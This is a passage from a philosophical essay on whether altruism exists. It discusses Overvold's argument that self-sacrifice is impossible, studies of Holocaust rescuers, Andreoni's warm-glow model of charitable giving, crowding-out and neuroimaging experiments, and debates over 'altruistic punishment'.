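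The sceptic can still say that the belief is unconscious and that nothing an experimenter tells the helper will change it. We can't disprove this, but we could make the same kind of claim about any motive. Perhaps everyone who seems to want money secretly wants only to please a dead parent, and no evidence could persuade us otherwise if we were determined to believe it. We normally judge motives by asking which explanation fits what people do in varied circumstances with the fewest special assumptions. By that standard, experiments can support the existence of altruism without proving it.

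### What the students' choices leave mixed

When Batson's group removed a selfish incentive, empathic people still helped. This is evidence that they didn't need the incentive, but not that it played no part when it was present. Nine of the eleven high-empathy students who would otherwise have had to watch eight more trials offered to take Elaine's place. The behavior of the students who were free to leave suggests that concern for her would usually have been enough to motivate this, as Schefczyk and Peacock's simple sufficiency condition requires. Even so, many of those nine may also have wanted to avoid watching more shocks.

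The results are therefore evidence against strong egoism but not against the impurity thesis, which holds that some selfish motive is always present. They also make it likely that many of the offers were altruistic in Kraut's weak sense, which requires only that concern for Elaine was part of the motive. They can't show that any particular offer met Clavien and Chapuisat's stricter definition, because a student who was free to leave could have both cared about Elaine and hoped to feel good about herself.

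Mixed motives are hardest to separate in the experiment with the strongest shocks. Students who felt empathy often left if they could, so whatever concern they had was not enough to make most of them accept real pain. They helped more when they would otherwise have had to keep watching. Some may have cared only about ending their own discomfort. Others may have been like the friend who agrees to go abroad once the trip offers something for him too. Their concern for Elaine was nearly enough to make them help, and the prospect of watching eight more trials gave them the additional reason they needed. Counting how many students agreed can't tell us which motive they had.

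## A soldier and a rescuer

A soldier throws himself on a grenade to save the others in his trench. Another soldier, in the same danger, pushes a comrade onto the grenade to save himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* uses these two cases to answer the claim that every act is selfish because the agent does what he most wants. Both soldiers do what they most want, but only the second seems selfish.

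Egoists usually reply that the first soldier was sparing himself years of guilt. That may be true of some soldiers, but there is no reason to think it is true of all of them. The philosopher Gregory Kavka can treat the soldier as an exception, without assuming he acted to avoid guilt. Under Kavka's milder theory, "predominant egoism", people act unselfishly only rarely, usually when they give up little and others gain a lot, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause.

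Suppose the first soldier did act to save the others. He seems to have given up a great deal, since he lost the rest of his life. But whether he ended up worse off than he could have been depends on what makes a life go well. According to one popular theory, he did the best thing he could for himself.

### Overvold's argument

According to that theory, a person's good consists in getting what she wants. Many defenders add that the wants that matter are those she would have if she knew the facts, since a traveller may prefer one flight only because he is wrong about the length of the stopover. Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, argued that such a theory makes self-sacrifice impossible:

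1. The best act for a person is the one she most wants to do, all things considered, when she is fully informed.
2. Whenever someone acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do.
3. So whenever someone acts voluntarily and fully informed, she does what is best for her.
4. An act is self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed and worse for the agent than something else she could have done.
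5. So nobody ever sacrifices herself.

Overvold thinks the conclusion is absurd and that the mistake is in step 1. His example is a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over, he arranges his own death to look like an accident, and his sons go to college and live happily. If the theory is right, he did what was best for himself. Overvold admits that people normally use "self-sacrifice" only for great losses, while step 4 would include even trivial ones, but the father's loss is as great as any.

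In step 2, Overvold uses "want" for any motive, including a sense of duty. In this broad sense, it is trivially true that we always act on our own desires, so step 2 is safe. But step 1 becomes much harder to believe, because it now implies that getting whatever I was moved to seek always leaves me better off. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) names ten writers who have raised some version of this objection, including the economist Amartya Sen, who accused the theory of "definitional egoism".

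### Counting only some desires

Overvold proposes counting a desire toward a person's self-interest only if what she wants could not come about at a given time unless she existed at that time. The soldier's comrades can survive whether or not he exists, so his wish for them to survive doesn't count, but his wish to watch his daughter grow up does, and he gives up the chance to do that.

Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If what I want most tonight is for my team to win, and they win, then surely the night went well for me in at least that respect. Overvold can say that the win benefits me through its effects, because I also want to be happy and to celebrate, and I have to exist for either. That reply works for most fans, though perhaps not for one who cares about the result itself and would want the win even if he never heard of it.

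The restriction also lets in too many desires. In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) imagines someone who wants to help a friend learn to ride a bicycle and buys him one at considerable cost to herself. She wants to be the one who helps him, which requires her to exist, so helping him would benefit her as much as getting anything else she wanted equally badly. The same goes for Nate, who wanted to be the one to free the woman trapped under the car, and for a soldier who wants to be the one who saves his comrades. Joshua May's question about who must benefit for a desire to be fulfilled would sort these cases better, but he designed it to classify motives, not to measure well-being.

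Appel (2021), in *Three Papers in Ethics*, argues that any line of this kind will look artificial. A lawyer may leave a case she cares about deeply to a colleague who knows that area of law better, and take one she hardly cares about. If a success benefits her only when she is involved in it, she benefits from winning her own case but not from her colleague's victory in the case she cares about.

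### A whole life's desires

Heathwood keeps every desire but changes how we count them. The view Overvold criticizes ranks the lives open to a person by her current preferences among them. Heathwood instead takes each life, adds up the desires she would have in it that are fulfilled, and subtracts those that aren't, giving stronger desires more weight. On his view, the life with the best balance is best for her, even if she now prefers another.

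On this view, the father did make a sacrifice. If he had lived, he would have felt guilty about the college fees from time to time, but he would have got over it and gone on to want and get many other things. His desire for his sons' education was very strong, but decades of other satisfied desires would have outweighed it. A young soldier likewise loses everything he would have wanted and got in the next fifty years. If so, step 1 is false, and Heathwood doesn't need to dispute step 2.

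People often knowingly choose a life that gives them less of what they will want, as when they put off going to the dentist, and some do it for better reasons. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan two futures. In one, she lives in luxury and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care. She can see that the first would suit her future self far better, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent now.

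Heathwood also has a reason for his method that is unrelated to sacrifice. People's feelings about their lives change, so a theory that ranks lives by present preference could count the same whole life as good for someone by her preferences at twenty and bad by her preferences at sixty. His method avoids this because the balance of satisfied desires over a lifetime doesn't depend on when we assess it.

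His method has more trouble with sacrifices that last only an evening. A woman badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but works at a soup kitchen instead because she thinks it is right, and the choice doesn't affect the rest of her life. If people always do what they most want, she wanted to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco, so she seems to have given up nothing. Heathwood replies that we have to look at the desires she would have had at the disco, for the song that was playing and the person she was dancing with. If those desires would have been strong enough, she missed a better evening. If she would have spent the whole night wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he thinks it is no longer clear that she lost anything. Appel agrees that the soup kitchen was then best for her, but still has the intuition that she acted self-sacrificially.

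Mariqueo-Russell's example is a volunteer who spends a sunny day handing out leaflets about air pollution instead of lying in the park. He feels as if he is acting against the strongest desires he has at that moment. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that he may be right, because desires don't always move us in proportion to their strength. A severely depressed man may long to go to his son's wedding but be unable to get out of bed. If people can act on a weaker desire over a stronger one, step 2 is false as well. A drawback of this proposal is that we could no longer infer what people most want from what they freely do. A critic could also say that the volunteer most wants to help and merely finds the work boring.

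### Pleasure, gratification and parts of the self

Hedonists can easily count the soldier's act as self-sacrifice. If well-being is pleasure without pain, he gave up all his future pleasure. Overvold considered this answer and rejected it because knowledge and achievement seem to make a life better too. Richard Brandt, who had held the theory Overvold attacked, came to prefer something close to hedonism. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, he suggests that what an event is worth to a person depends on the total gratification she would get from it if she were fully informed. He adds that self-sacrifice seems to require believing that one is acting for someone else's benefit, which would exclude the spiteful litigant.

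Another option is an objective theory, on which things such as knowledge or virtue are good for people whether or not they want them. This can seem paternalistic. If a man has no false beliefs and all his preferences favour ignoring other people's troubles, it is hard to accept that his welfare lies in helping them. If virtue is one of the goods, Overvold's problem may also return, because the soldier's courage would be part of his own good.

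The philosopher Connie Rosati rejects step 4 rather than the theory of well-being, denying that self-interest and self-sacrifice have to be opposed. Her main examples, also discussed in Carbonell's *Sacrifices of Self* (2014), are sacrifices of "life, limbs, and loves", which are so closely connected to the self that giving them up means giving up part of oneself. Rosati thinks a person can sacrifice one such part of her good for another, provided she acts out of regard for somebody else, even if the act is in her interest overall. On this view, the father would have sacrificed himself even if dying had been the best thing for him.

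Appel objects that people also sacrifice money and pleasure. A graduate student who gives her savings of several thousand dollars to famine relief has surely sacrificed something, though the money wasn't part of who she was. Rosati could call this a sacrifice without calling it *self*-sacrifice, but then her account doesn't help determine what an ordinary altruist must give up.

Carbonell counts gross losses as sacrifices, because later gains often fail to make up for what a person gave up. In her example, the federal agent William Queen had to give up weekends and birthdays with his children while undercover in a motorcycle gang, and whatever he gained from the operation did not give him that time back.

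Appel thinks self-sacrifice depends on motives, not outcomes. In Paris, Mamoudou Gassama climbed the outside of a building to rescue a child dangling from a balcony four storeys up, and the French president then granted him citizenship. The climb turned out to be the best thing he could have done for himself, yet it seems self-sacrificial. But a definition that counts expected losses already includes him, along with the rescuer who got an unexpected reward after the house fire, so the example doesn't show that losses are irrelevant.

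### People who hid Jews

Some people in Nazi-occupied Europe risked their lives for years to hide Jews. Samuel and Pearl Oliner interviewed 406 of these rescuers and 150 survivors for their book *The Altruistic Personality* (1988). They also interviewed 126 people who had not rescued anyone, or who made unconfirmed claims to have rescued Jews or fought in the resistance.

*Altruism Versus Self-Interest* (Badhwar, 1993) gives many of their figures. When they first helped, 54% of the rescuers felt their lives or welfare were at extreme risk, 23% felt a moderate risk and 18% felt none. More than 70% took only minutes to decide. Two-thirds helped because someone asked them to, and most kept helping for two to five years.

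The Oliners defined altruism in a way they could measure. According to Cal Poly Humboldt's *Definitions*, the behaviour must be voluntary, aim at helping another, involve high risk or sacrifice, and bring no external reward. A rescuer can therefore gain self-respect, an internal reward, and still count as an altruist.

The Oliners' sample excluded people who hid Jews for pay, so these interviews can't show that nobody did. About 95% of the rescuers had official recognition from Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, which requires evidence that a rescuer expected no material or social reward.

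The political scientist Kristen Monroe and two colleagues interviewed rescuers between 1988 and 1990, for between two and almost twenty hours each. For comparison, they also talked to five non-rescuers and five entrepreneurs. According to *Past the Whirlpool of Selfishness*, a review of Monroe's later book, her rescuers had not expected money, future favours, praise or even relief from guilt. Monroe concluded that altruists share one trait: they see themselves as "bound to all mankind through a common humanity" (quoted in First Things' *Remembering the Rescuers*).

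Facing History & Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue* notes that most rescuers called what they had done "normal" or said that anyone would have done the same. One of Monroe's rescuers compared the danger to flying. He disliked flying and knew that there had just been three major crashes, but he was not going to cancel next week's trip. His own safety affected how carefully he helped, but not his decision to help.

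These rescuers were describing decisions they had made more than forty years earlier and had since been honoured for, so their accounts of their motives could be wrong. Their actions are better evidence, because it is hard to think of a selfish aim that hiding strangers for three years would have served better than turning them away.

Most of the Oliners' rescuers felt they had received enough in return. They mentioned the satisfaction of having done something, the gratitude of the Jewish community and lasting ties with the people they had saved. "I respect myself for doing it," one said. Monroe's group interviewed Irene, a forced labourer who had hidden Jews. When a German major found out, she had to become his mistress to keep him silent. Decades later she said she felt "very rich" and would change nothing, because the people she had saved now had children of their own.

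### Helping as self-affirmation

Badhwar argues that many of these rescues were self-interested as well as altruistic. She is attacking a long tradition in moral philosophy, from Kant to Rawls and Nagel, that treats concern for one's own interests as having no moral worth in itself. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The rescuers acted out of concern for other people for those people's own sake, so they acted altruistically.
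2. Anyone with a full sense of self cares which of her own dispositions move her to act, and has an interest in affirming the ones she approves of.
3. For many rescuers, concern for other human beings was central to their sense of who they were.
4. By rescuing people, they affirmed who they were, and so served an important interest of their own.
5. So the same acts were both altruistic and self-interested.

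Step 2 draws on Harry Frankfurt's idea of a "wanton", a being who doesn't care which desires move him. Badhwar points out that a rescuer who was indifferent to her own kindness would be selfless in a worrying way, since nobody could rely on her. She limits step 3 to rescuers who acted spontaneously and felt they had no choice. Other rescuers may have identified less strongly with the people they helped, and may have helped even though they judged it to be against their interests.

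Magda Trocmé seems to fit the description. She lived in Le Chambon, a French village that sheltered refugees, and said of her readiness to help whoever came to her door, "it is a way of handling myself". The psychologist Eva Fogelman writes in Yad Vashem's *The Rescuer Self* that rescuing people expressed core values from childhood and became a lasting part of the rescuer's identity.

Step 4 needs care because people express who they are in almost everything they do wholeheartedly. The soldier who pushes his comrade onto the grenade may be affirming that he always looks after himself first. If affirming oneself is enough to make an act self-interested, nearly all wholehearted action is self-interested, and we are close to Overvold's step 3 again. Badhwar could answer that the interest in self-affirmation is much deeper than an interest in getting whatever one wants. For Trocmé, turning a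 refugee away would have meant betraying herself, which is a real loss.

Serving an interest is also different from acting in order to serve it. Trocmé may have affirmed who she was without thinking about it, in which case the affirmation was at most a foreseen benefit, like Anna's pleasure in giving blood. But the Oliners wrote that the main goal of rescuers who acted on principle was to reaffirm their principles. Badhwar doubts that this was their main goal but accepts that it was one of their goals, which would help to explain why some tried to help even when they expected to fail. These rescuers had mixed motives, like Ben the blood donor, so they don't meet the definition that allows only other-directed motives. A definition that excludes people who risked death to hide strangers, because they also wanted to stay true to themselves, is probably too strict.

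### Dying for one's friends

Aristotle went further than Badhwar. In Book IX of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he writes that the good person loves himself in the best sense, because he wants what is noblest for himself. Such a person will give up money and honours for his friends or his country, and will die for them if necessary. He would rather live nobly for one year than live an ordinary life for many. Aristotle considers the nobility he gains a greater good than anything he gives up. If Aristotle is right, the soldier on the grenade gained more than he lost.

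Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, describes a form of egoism from the ancient world which holds that a person's good consists largely or entirely in acting virtuously. "Consists" here means that virtuous action is a component of the person's good, rather than only a means to it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kraut illustrates this distinction with breakfast, which may consist of cereal, juice and coffee. We also need spoons and mugs, but they are not part of the breakfast.

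A rescuer who hides a family in her attic may later receive a medal or the family's friendship. These benefits might never come, and she could have got similar ones in another way. But if a good life consists partly in acting generously, she already has that good while she is hiding the family, and she could not get it without helping. A drug might have given Lincoln peace of mind while the pigs drowned, but he would not have acted kindly.

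Aristotle insists that a true friend wants the other person's good for that person's sake. One might still object that the soldier seems to be dying for his own nobility, with his comrades as the occasion for it. Bernard Williams called a similar preoccupation with one's own virtue "moral self-indulgence". Kraut agrees that Aristotle's ethics would be objectionably self-regarding if treating others well were merely a means to one's own well-being. But an act isn't generous unless it aims at someone else's good, so a man who cared only about being noble would fail to achieve that. Only people who have an ultimate desire for somebody else's good can gain the good that consists in helping.

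I think that is a good reply, and it suggests a way to tell the two kinds of helper apart. Suppose a refugee family finds a safer house down the road. A rescuer who mainly wanted to be noble would be disappointed, while one who cared about the family would be relieved. Trocmé said, "I do not hunt around to find people to help." Her husband André, the village pastor, was grateful to the refugees for giving him the chance to help them, which sounds a little more like Aristotle's self-lover. Badhwar thinks his strong sense of the worth of each life would have been enough to make him help anyway.

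A second difficulty remains despite this reply. Aristotle holds that treating others well never makes a person worse off, so a good person who knew this would never be altruistic in Kraut's strong sense, which requires her to expect a loss. Kraut considers this a serious problem and suggests that Aristotle's position would have been stronger if he had said that people should ultimately act for the good of others as well as their own. It is also hard to believe that a few seconds of courage are worth more to a soldier of twenty than the rest of his life. Badhwar's argument doesn't need that claim, because helping may be part of a good life and still harm the helper more than it benefits her.

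### Worse off than what?

Anyone who defines altruism by what the helper loses has to say what kind of good must be lost. The soldier loses pleasure and the satisfaction of many desires but, according to Aristotle, gains overall. The Oliners avoided this problem by looking at danger and external rewards, and biologists avoid it by counting offspring. Both approaches are workable for research, but neither shows whether a rescuer's life went better or worse for her, which is what most people mean when they ask if she made a sacrifice.

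The definition must also specify the period over which gains and losses count. Irene lost a great deal during the war but felt rich in old age, and Gassama put himself in danger for a moment but benefited for years. Counting only what they could expect when they acted excludes luck, but it doesn't settle how far ahead to look.

The choice of alternative matters just as much. Suppose the soldier is so close to the grenade that it will kill him if he stands still. By falling on it, he loses almost nothing compared with standing still, but he loses the rest of his life compared with diving behind a wall. Even if there is no wall, he could have survived by pushing a comrade onto the grenade, as the second soldier did. Heathwood's test compares an act with every alternative, so by that test he gave up his life even here. But by the same test, anyone who refrains from a profitable murder also takes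 a loss. A sensible definition would probably leave out alternatives that the agent had no right to take.

Conscience causes a further problem for definitions that require a net loss. Heathwood considers a donor who would feel so guilty about not giving that she is better off giving, and concludes that she makes no literal sacrifice. Two rescuers might take the same risk to hide the same family. The first could have turned them away without guilt, but the second would never have forgiven herself. The second loses less by helping, because refusing would have been so bad for her. A definition that requires a net loss is therefore more likely to exclude her than the first rescuer.

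## A donor who enjoys giving

A woman with £100 to spare gives £40 of it to a small food bank. She tells nobody, pays through a website that hides her name, and feels pleased for the rest of the evening. She can hardly have done it for thanks or admiration. She may have given for the pleasure, like Clara the blood donor, or only foreseen it, like Anna, or wanted both to feed people and to enjoy it, like Ben.

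Economists call this kind of pleasure *warm glow*. James Andreoni, who coined the term, used it to explain why people give to charity. Bianchi, Cova and Tieffenbach (2023), in *Is the warm glow actually warm?*, point out that his explanation contains two claims: that people get pleasure from giving, and that they give because they expect the pleasure. Psychologists have a lot of evidence for the first. The philosopher Toby Ord, who decided to give away everything he earns above £18,000, told the BBC that "you feel more satisfied with what you're doing with your life". He didn't say that he gives to feel that way, and as Butler saw, people also enjoy getting what they wanted for reasons other than pleasure.

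Bianchi and colleagues studied where this pleasure comes from by asking 261 Americans to recall a donation to strangers and, in a second study, giving people the chance to make one. People enjoyed giving more if it made them think well of their own character, if they believed the gift had helped, and if they felt a sense of communion with others. We would expect someone who already wanted to help to enjoy having helped, but taking pleasure in one's own virtue is more self-regarding.

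### Andreoni's model

In *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni lists social pressure, guilt and sympathy alongside warm glow as possible influences on donors. His model, which he first published in 1989, leaves out the psychological detail. A donor's utility, which measures how highly she ranks an outcome, depends on three amounts:

U = U(*x*, *G*, *g*)

Here *x* is what she keeps, *G* is the total the charity receives and *g* is her own gift. Her gift therefore counts twice, once as part of the total and once on its own.

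Economists call a donor a *pure altruist* if she cares about *x* and *G* but not about *g* in itself. A donor who cares about *x* and *g* but not *G* gives only for the warm glow. Andreoni suggested calling her preferences "egoistic", according to EconPort's *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*. An *impure altruist* cares about all three.

Economists call a donor a pure altruist if she doesn't mind whose money pays for the result, whereas philosophers use the term for someone who helps with no self-interested motive. Mayr, Harbaugh and Tankersley (2009), who find the economists' label confusing, give the example in *Neuroeconomics of Charitable Giving and Philanthropy* of someone who donates $100 towards a bridge. If she wants the bridge so that she can drive over it, she is a pure altruist in the economists' sense but not an altruist at all in the philosophers' sense.

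The difference between the economists' types shows up when somebody else starts to pay. Suppose the woman gives the food bank £40 and other people give £60, so it has £100. The council then taxes her £10 and passes the money to the food bank. If she is a pure altruist, she cuts her gift to £30. She wanted £60 left for herself and £100 for the food bank, and giving £30 restores both amounts. The tax has *crowded out* her gift pound for pound.

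If she also values giving, £30 is no longer enough, because her own gift would be £10 smaller than the one she chose before. How much more she gives depends on how much she values it. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a formula in which each extra pound matters less the more there already is:

U = *a* ln *x* + *b* ln *G* + *c* ln *g*, where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

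The weights below are invented so that all three donors give £40 before the tax.

| Donor | Weights on *x*, *G* and *g* | Gift after the tax | Keeps | Food bank receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 0.375, 0.625, 0 | £30 | £60 | £100 |
| Impure altruist | 0.42, 0.50, 0.08 | About £33 | About £57 | About £103 |
| Warm glow only | 0.60, 0, 0.40 | £36 | £54 | £106 |

The third donor ignores what the food bank receives from others. She always gives 40% of what she has, so she cuts her gift only because the tax has made her poorer.

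Andreoni added warm glow because pure altruism did not fit the facts well. As Mayr and colleagues explain, if people cared only about the total given, then in a large society almost everyone would leave the giving to the few who cared most. But 89% of American households gave something in 2003. Each dollar of government spending also usually reduces donations by much less than a dollar, and one analysis of gifts to public radio found almost no effect.

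### Books for children after a fire

Crowding out is hard to measure in ordinary life, partly because charities change their fundraising when other money comes in and partly because donors rarely know what others have given. Ottoni-Wilhelm and his co-authors avoided both problems by pairing each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had been badly damaged by fire. A foundation paid a fixed sum towards books for the child, and the student could add to it from her own $40 or $46. Nobody else was giving these children books, so the student decided the total. Each student made six such decisions, and the experimenters carried out one chosen at random. The students gave $20.82 on average.

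To imitate a $6 tax, the experimenters raised the foundation's payment from $4 to $10 and cut the student's own money from $46 to $40. The students reduced their gifts by 94% of the $6, which is statistically indistinguishable from the full amount. When the foundation's payment rose from $28 to $34 instead, they reduced their gifts by only 77% of the $6. After a correction for students who gave everything or nothing, the figures were 97% and 82%.

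The students would have looked like pure altruists in the first comparison alone, but not in the second alone. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues explain why the results could differ. Once a child has plenty of books, a few more dollars help the child less, but giving them may feel just as good, so the pleasure of giving becomes a larger part of the reason for giving the last dollar. Their model predicts this fall in crowding out, though the evidence for the fall is modest (p = 0.07).

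Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie had argued in a 2014 working paper of the same title that the field needed a prediction like this. Andreoni had designed his model to explain incomplete crowding out, so further findings of incomplete crowding out were weak support for it.

They also used the six decisions to estimate each student's preferences. They classed 43.5% as pure altruists, 38.8% as impure altruists and 9% as giving only for the warm glow. They could not estimate preferences for the remaining students, who gave nearly the same extreme answer every time. Most of the impure altruists put more weight on the child's books than on their own giving.

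### Gifts that change nothing

Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, found a very different mixture with a simpler test. They gave 357 people online 100 points each, worth £1, and asked how many they wanted to donate to a charity of their choice. The experimenters would top up any donation to 100 points, so a participant's gift made no difference to what the charity received. Afterwards, participants who had points left got an unexpected second chance to give, this time without a top-up.

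About 36% gave only the first time, when their money left the charity no better off, and Chan and colleagues class them as warm-glow givers. Another 9% gave only the second time, when it would help the charity, and count as pure altruists. The 48% who gave both times count as impure altruists, and 6% never gave. In total, more than four in five people gave the first time.

Participants who gave in the first round may have had reasons other than pleasure. Their gifts saved the experimenters money, which some may have thought was fair. Others may have wanted to do their share, or may not have thought hard about a rule that affected at most a pound. When Chan and colleagues asked what had mattered most the last time participants gave to charity, 37% chose the total given by everyone, 23% chose the amount they gave themselves and 40% chose something else. People whose choices in the experiment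 looked more altruistic were more likely to answer that the total mattered most, but the choices of people who gave that answer didn't differ significantly from those of people who answered that their own amount did.

The difference between the two experiments suggests that a person's mix of motives can vary from gift to gift. A student who knows that a particular child will get books only through her has a good reason to think about the child, while someone giving away pennies that the charity will receive anyway has little to think about except her own part in the gift.

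Motives may also change with practice. Grunewald, Oslislo and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Charitable Giving*, analysed nearly 7.6 million payments from more than 127,000 regular donors to a large charity in Germany, and the 52 fundraising letters it sent them over six years. Some letters asked for a single extra gift, and others asked donors to raise their monthly payment. Compared with donors who had received no appeal for an extra gift, those who had recently given one raised their payments by nearly four times as much, and those who had ignored the appeal raised theirs by less than half as much. The effect of ignoring the appeal faded within about three months, while the effect of giving lasted longer.

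Grunewald and colleagues explain this with a stock of "virtue capital", which grows when people give and shrinks when they refuse. Their model combines warm glow, self-image and the wish to look good into a single private return from giving, so we can't use it to tell which of these the donors wanted. People who give to a cause may also come to care more about it. That would help explain why they give again, but it would not be a return to the donor.

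### Inside the scanner

Brain imaging seems to offer a more direct way to find out whether donors give for pleasure. In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while money moved between their accounts and a local food bank. Half the transfers were compulsory, like a tax. The women could accept or refuse the other half, and the experimenters promised not to find out what they chose.

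Activity in the ventral striatum, an area that responds to rewards such as food and money, rose when a woman received money. It also rose when the food bank received money, even if she had no choice. Women whose reward areas responded more to the food bank's gains than to their own accepted 58% of the costly voluntary transfers, compared with 31% among women who showed the opposite pattern.

The women also reported about 10% more satisfaction when transfers were voluntary, and some reward areas were more active. This may be partly because they could refuse transfers they disliked, and they refused 55% of those that cost them money. But a difference remained after Harbaugh and colleagues allowed for this. They conclude that the women had both kinds of motive. They take the women's response to the food bank's gains under compulsion as evidence of pure altruism, and their stronger response when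 they chose to give as evidence of warm glow.

The compulsory transfers are some evidence of what the women valued. A woman who watches a computer take her money isn't choosing to give, so she can't be giving in order to feel good. If she is pleased that the food bank has more, the most likely reason is that she wanted it to have more. An egoist could say that the women who got the most pleasure from the food bank's gains gave more often because they had more pleasure to gain by giving. This explanation and the altruistic one predict the same brain activity, so the scans can't show which is right.

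Activity in a reward area also doesn't show what somebody was aiming at. Harbaugh and his co-authors cite an earlier study that found activity in the striatum when people punished unfair players in a game, and they suggest that the brain values very different things in a "common neural currency". If so, we should expect this activity whenever people get something they want, whether that is dinner, revenge or a full food bank. The comparison between the two groups is also fairly uncertain because it included only 19 women.

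### What crowding out leaves open

Incomplete crowding out doesn't show that a donor wants pleasure either. Suppose the woman with £100 gives 40% of her income because she believes she owes it to people poorer than herself. When the council takes £10, she has £90 and gives £36, the same as the donor who gives only for the warm glow. But she is following a principle and might take no pleasure in it. Another donor might sponsor a particular family and maintain most of her gift because the council's £10 won't reach them. In Andreoni's model, the value she puts on her own gift would count as warm glow, even though she gives for the family's sake.

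Complete crowding out doesn't prove that a donor is unselfish. Someone who gives only so that he can stop worrying about an empty food bank and sleep would be satisfied once its shelves were full, no matter who filled them, so he would cut his gift to £30 and count as a pure altruist.

Mayr and colleagues ask whether pure altruists or warm-glow givers are less selfish. They first say that both donate only because it increases their utility, so both are selfish in that sense. This repeats the argument about acting on one's own desires, with "utility" in place of "satisfaction". Their next distinction is better. When the money helps the poor, they think it reasonable to call a gift more altruistic if it comes from concern for the poor than from a wish to be the one giving.

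We could learn more about why the pleased donor gives by watching what else she does. If the act of giving is what pleases her, £5 might please her nearly as much as £40, and she has little reason to ask what the food bank does with the money. Suppose she hears that a duller charity feeds twice as many people per pound, and switches to it although she expects to enjoy giving to it less. That would be good evidence that she wants people to eat, though it wouldn't show that the pleasure plays no part.

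The pleasure of giving is probably part of the motive for many donors. *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money than Appeals to Recipient Benefits?* reports a field experiment with 540,000 Alaskans who could give through a state programme. People who received a message about the warm glow of giving were 4.5% more likely to give than people who received no such message, and they gave 20% more. A message about the benefits to recipients had no effect on average donations. This is better evidence for Andreoni's second claim than any crowding-out figure, because the warm-glow message changed what people expected to feel, or at least reminded them of it. But the experiment shows only what increased giving. People who were already giving may have been thinking of the recipients all along, which would also explain why reminding them made no difference.

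Adding a selfish reason can also change how much an unselfish one counts. Kahn, Chib and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would put up with physical discomfort to earn money for charity, and sometimes offered to pay them as well. People accepted more often when they were paid, but the size of the donation then made less difference to their decision. Some of them were presumably willing to help without pay. If they still cared about the charity when they were paid, they were altruists in Kraut's weak sense in both cases, though the payment made their motives more mixed.

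### Paying to punish

Economists also use the word "altruistic" for acts that are not kind. Suppose four strangers have £10 each and can put money into a pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Three put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing. The pot grows from £30 to £60 and each player gets £15, so the cheat has £25 and the others have £15. The experimenter then lets one of the others pay £1 to reduce the cheat's money by £3. The players are anonymous and will never meet again, so she can't expect to get her pound back.

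In experiments like this, many people pay to punish a cheat, including some onlookers who lost nothing. Economists call this *altruistic punishment* because it costs the punisher money and makes the cheat more likely to cooperate with other people in future.

Clavien and Chapuisat explain that economists became so interested in these games because they were arguing against a crude picture of human beings, often called *homo economicus*, in which people care only about their own money and pleasure. If that picture were right, nobody would send money to an anonymous stranger or pay to punish one. A critic can attack it by showing either that people *behave* otherwise or that they *want* something else. Both work as objections, which may be why so many writers shift between the two.

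Fehr and Fischbacher defined altruism by behaviour but then wrote about "altruistic motives". They argued roughly that people reward and punish more when they can build a reputation, so selfish motives explain the increase. Some people still reward and punish when they can't build a reputation, so altruistic motives must explain that. The first step is reasonable. The second assumes that people who aren't hoping for material gain must be acting out of concern for others, which overlooks the wish for revenge that seems to move most punishers.

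Clavien and Chapuisat find the same shift in how researchers describe *strong reciprocity*, the tendency to cooperate and to punish those who don't, even at a loss. Researchers sometimes describe it as a pattern of behaviour and sometimes as a willingness or motive. De Quervain and colleagues call such punishment altruistic "in the biological sense". But biologists judge altruism by its effect on the number of offspring over a lifetime, and we can't infer that from the loss of a pound in a laboratory.

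### Is behavioural altruism worth keeping?

McCullough would like scientists to give up the behavioural concept. He argues that a good scientific category is a *natural kind*, whose members share causes, functions or some other deep property. We can infer a lot about something if we know it is water, because all water has the same molecular structure, but if we know only that one person gave something up and another benefited, we can't infer why. He compares behavioural altruism with a category he made up, "anthrosonic" things, which covers every sound people make with their bodies, from sneezes to knuckle-cracking.

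In his examples, a man reports for jury duty to avoid being held in contempt of court, gives away old furniture to make room in his garage, and holds a door for a woman whose autograph he wants. An insurance company pays for a customer's knee scan. In the trust game, an investor sends some of her $10 to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides whether to send any back. Some economists call the investor's transfer altruistic, even though she may be hoping for a profit.

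These examples count against the loose definition that McCullough quotes, which covers any costly act that benefits someone else. They are less of a problem for Clavien and Chapuisat's version, which excludes acts with a foreseeable return. The investor may make a profit, the insurer has collected premiums, and the man gets his space in the garage. That leaves a smaller category, which includes anonymous donors and people who pay to punish strangers. McCullough can still say that their acts have no common cause, since one donor may act from sympathy, another from duty, and a punisher from anger.

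That is right, but a category can be useful without being a natural kind. Doctors record fevers, although infections, drugs and heatstroke can all cause them, because a fever is a sign that something needs explaining. Behavioural altruism in the stricter sense can be useful in a similar way. If a woman gives £40 and can't expect anything material in return, we can rule out an ordinary expectation of profit as the cause of her gift, even though we don't yet know what the cause was. McCullough doesn't object to the evolutionary concept of altruism or to Batson's motivational one. Researchers could avoid most of the confusion by calling the behaviour "costly helping" until they have evidence of a motive.

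A different criticism of preference altruism is that it includes even the donor who gives in the hope of Paradise. Clavien and Chapuisat accept that this makes it a poor guide to morality, since it can make people look more concerned for others than they are. But they defend it as a tool for economists, who can put a stable preference for giving into a utility function and predict behaviour without asking where the preference came from.

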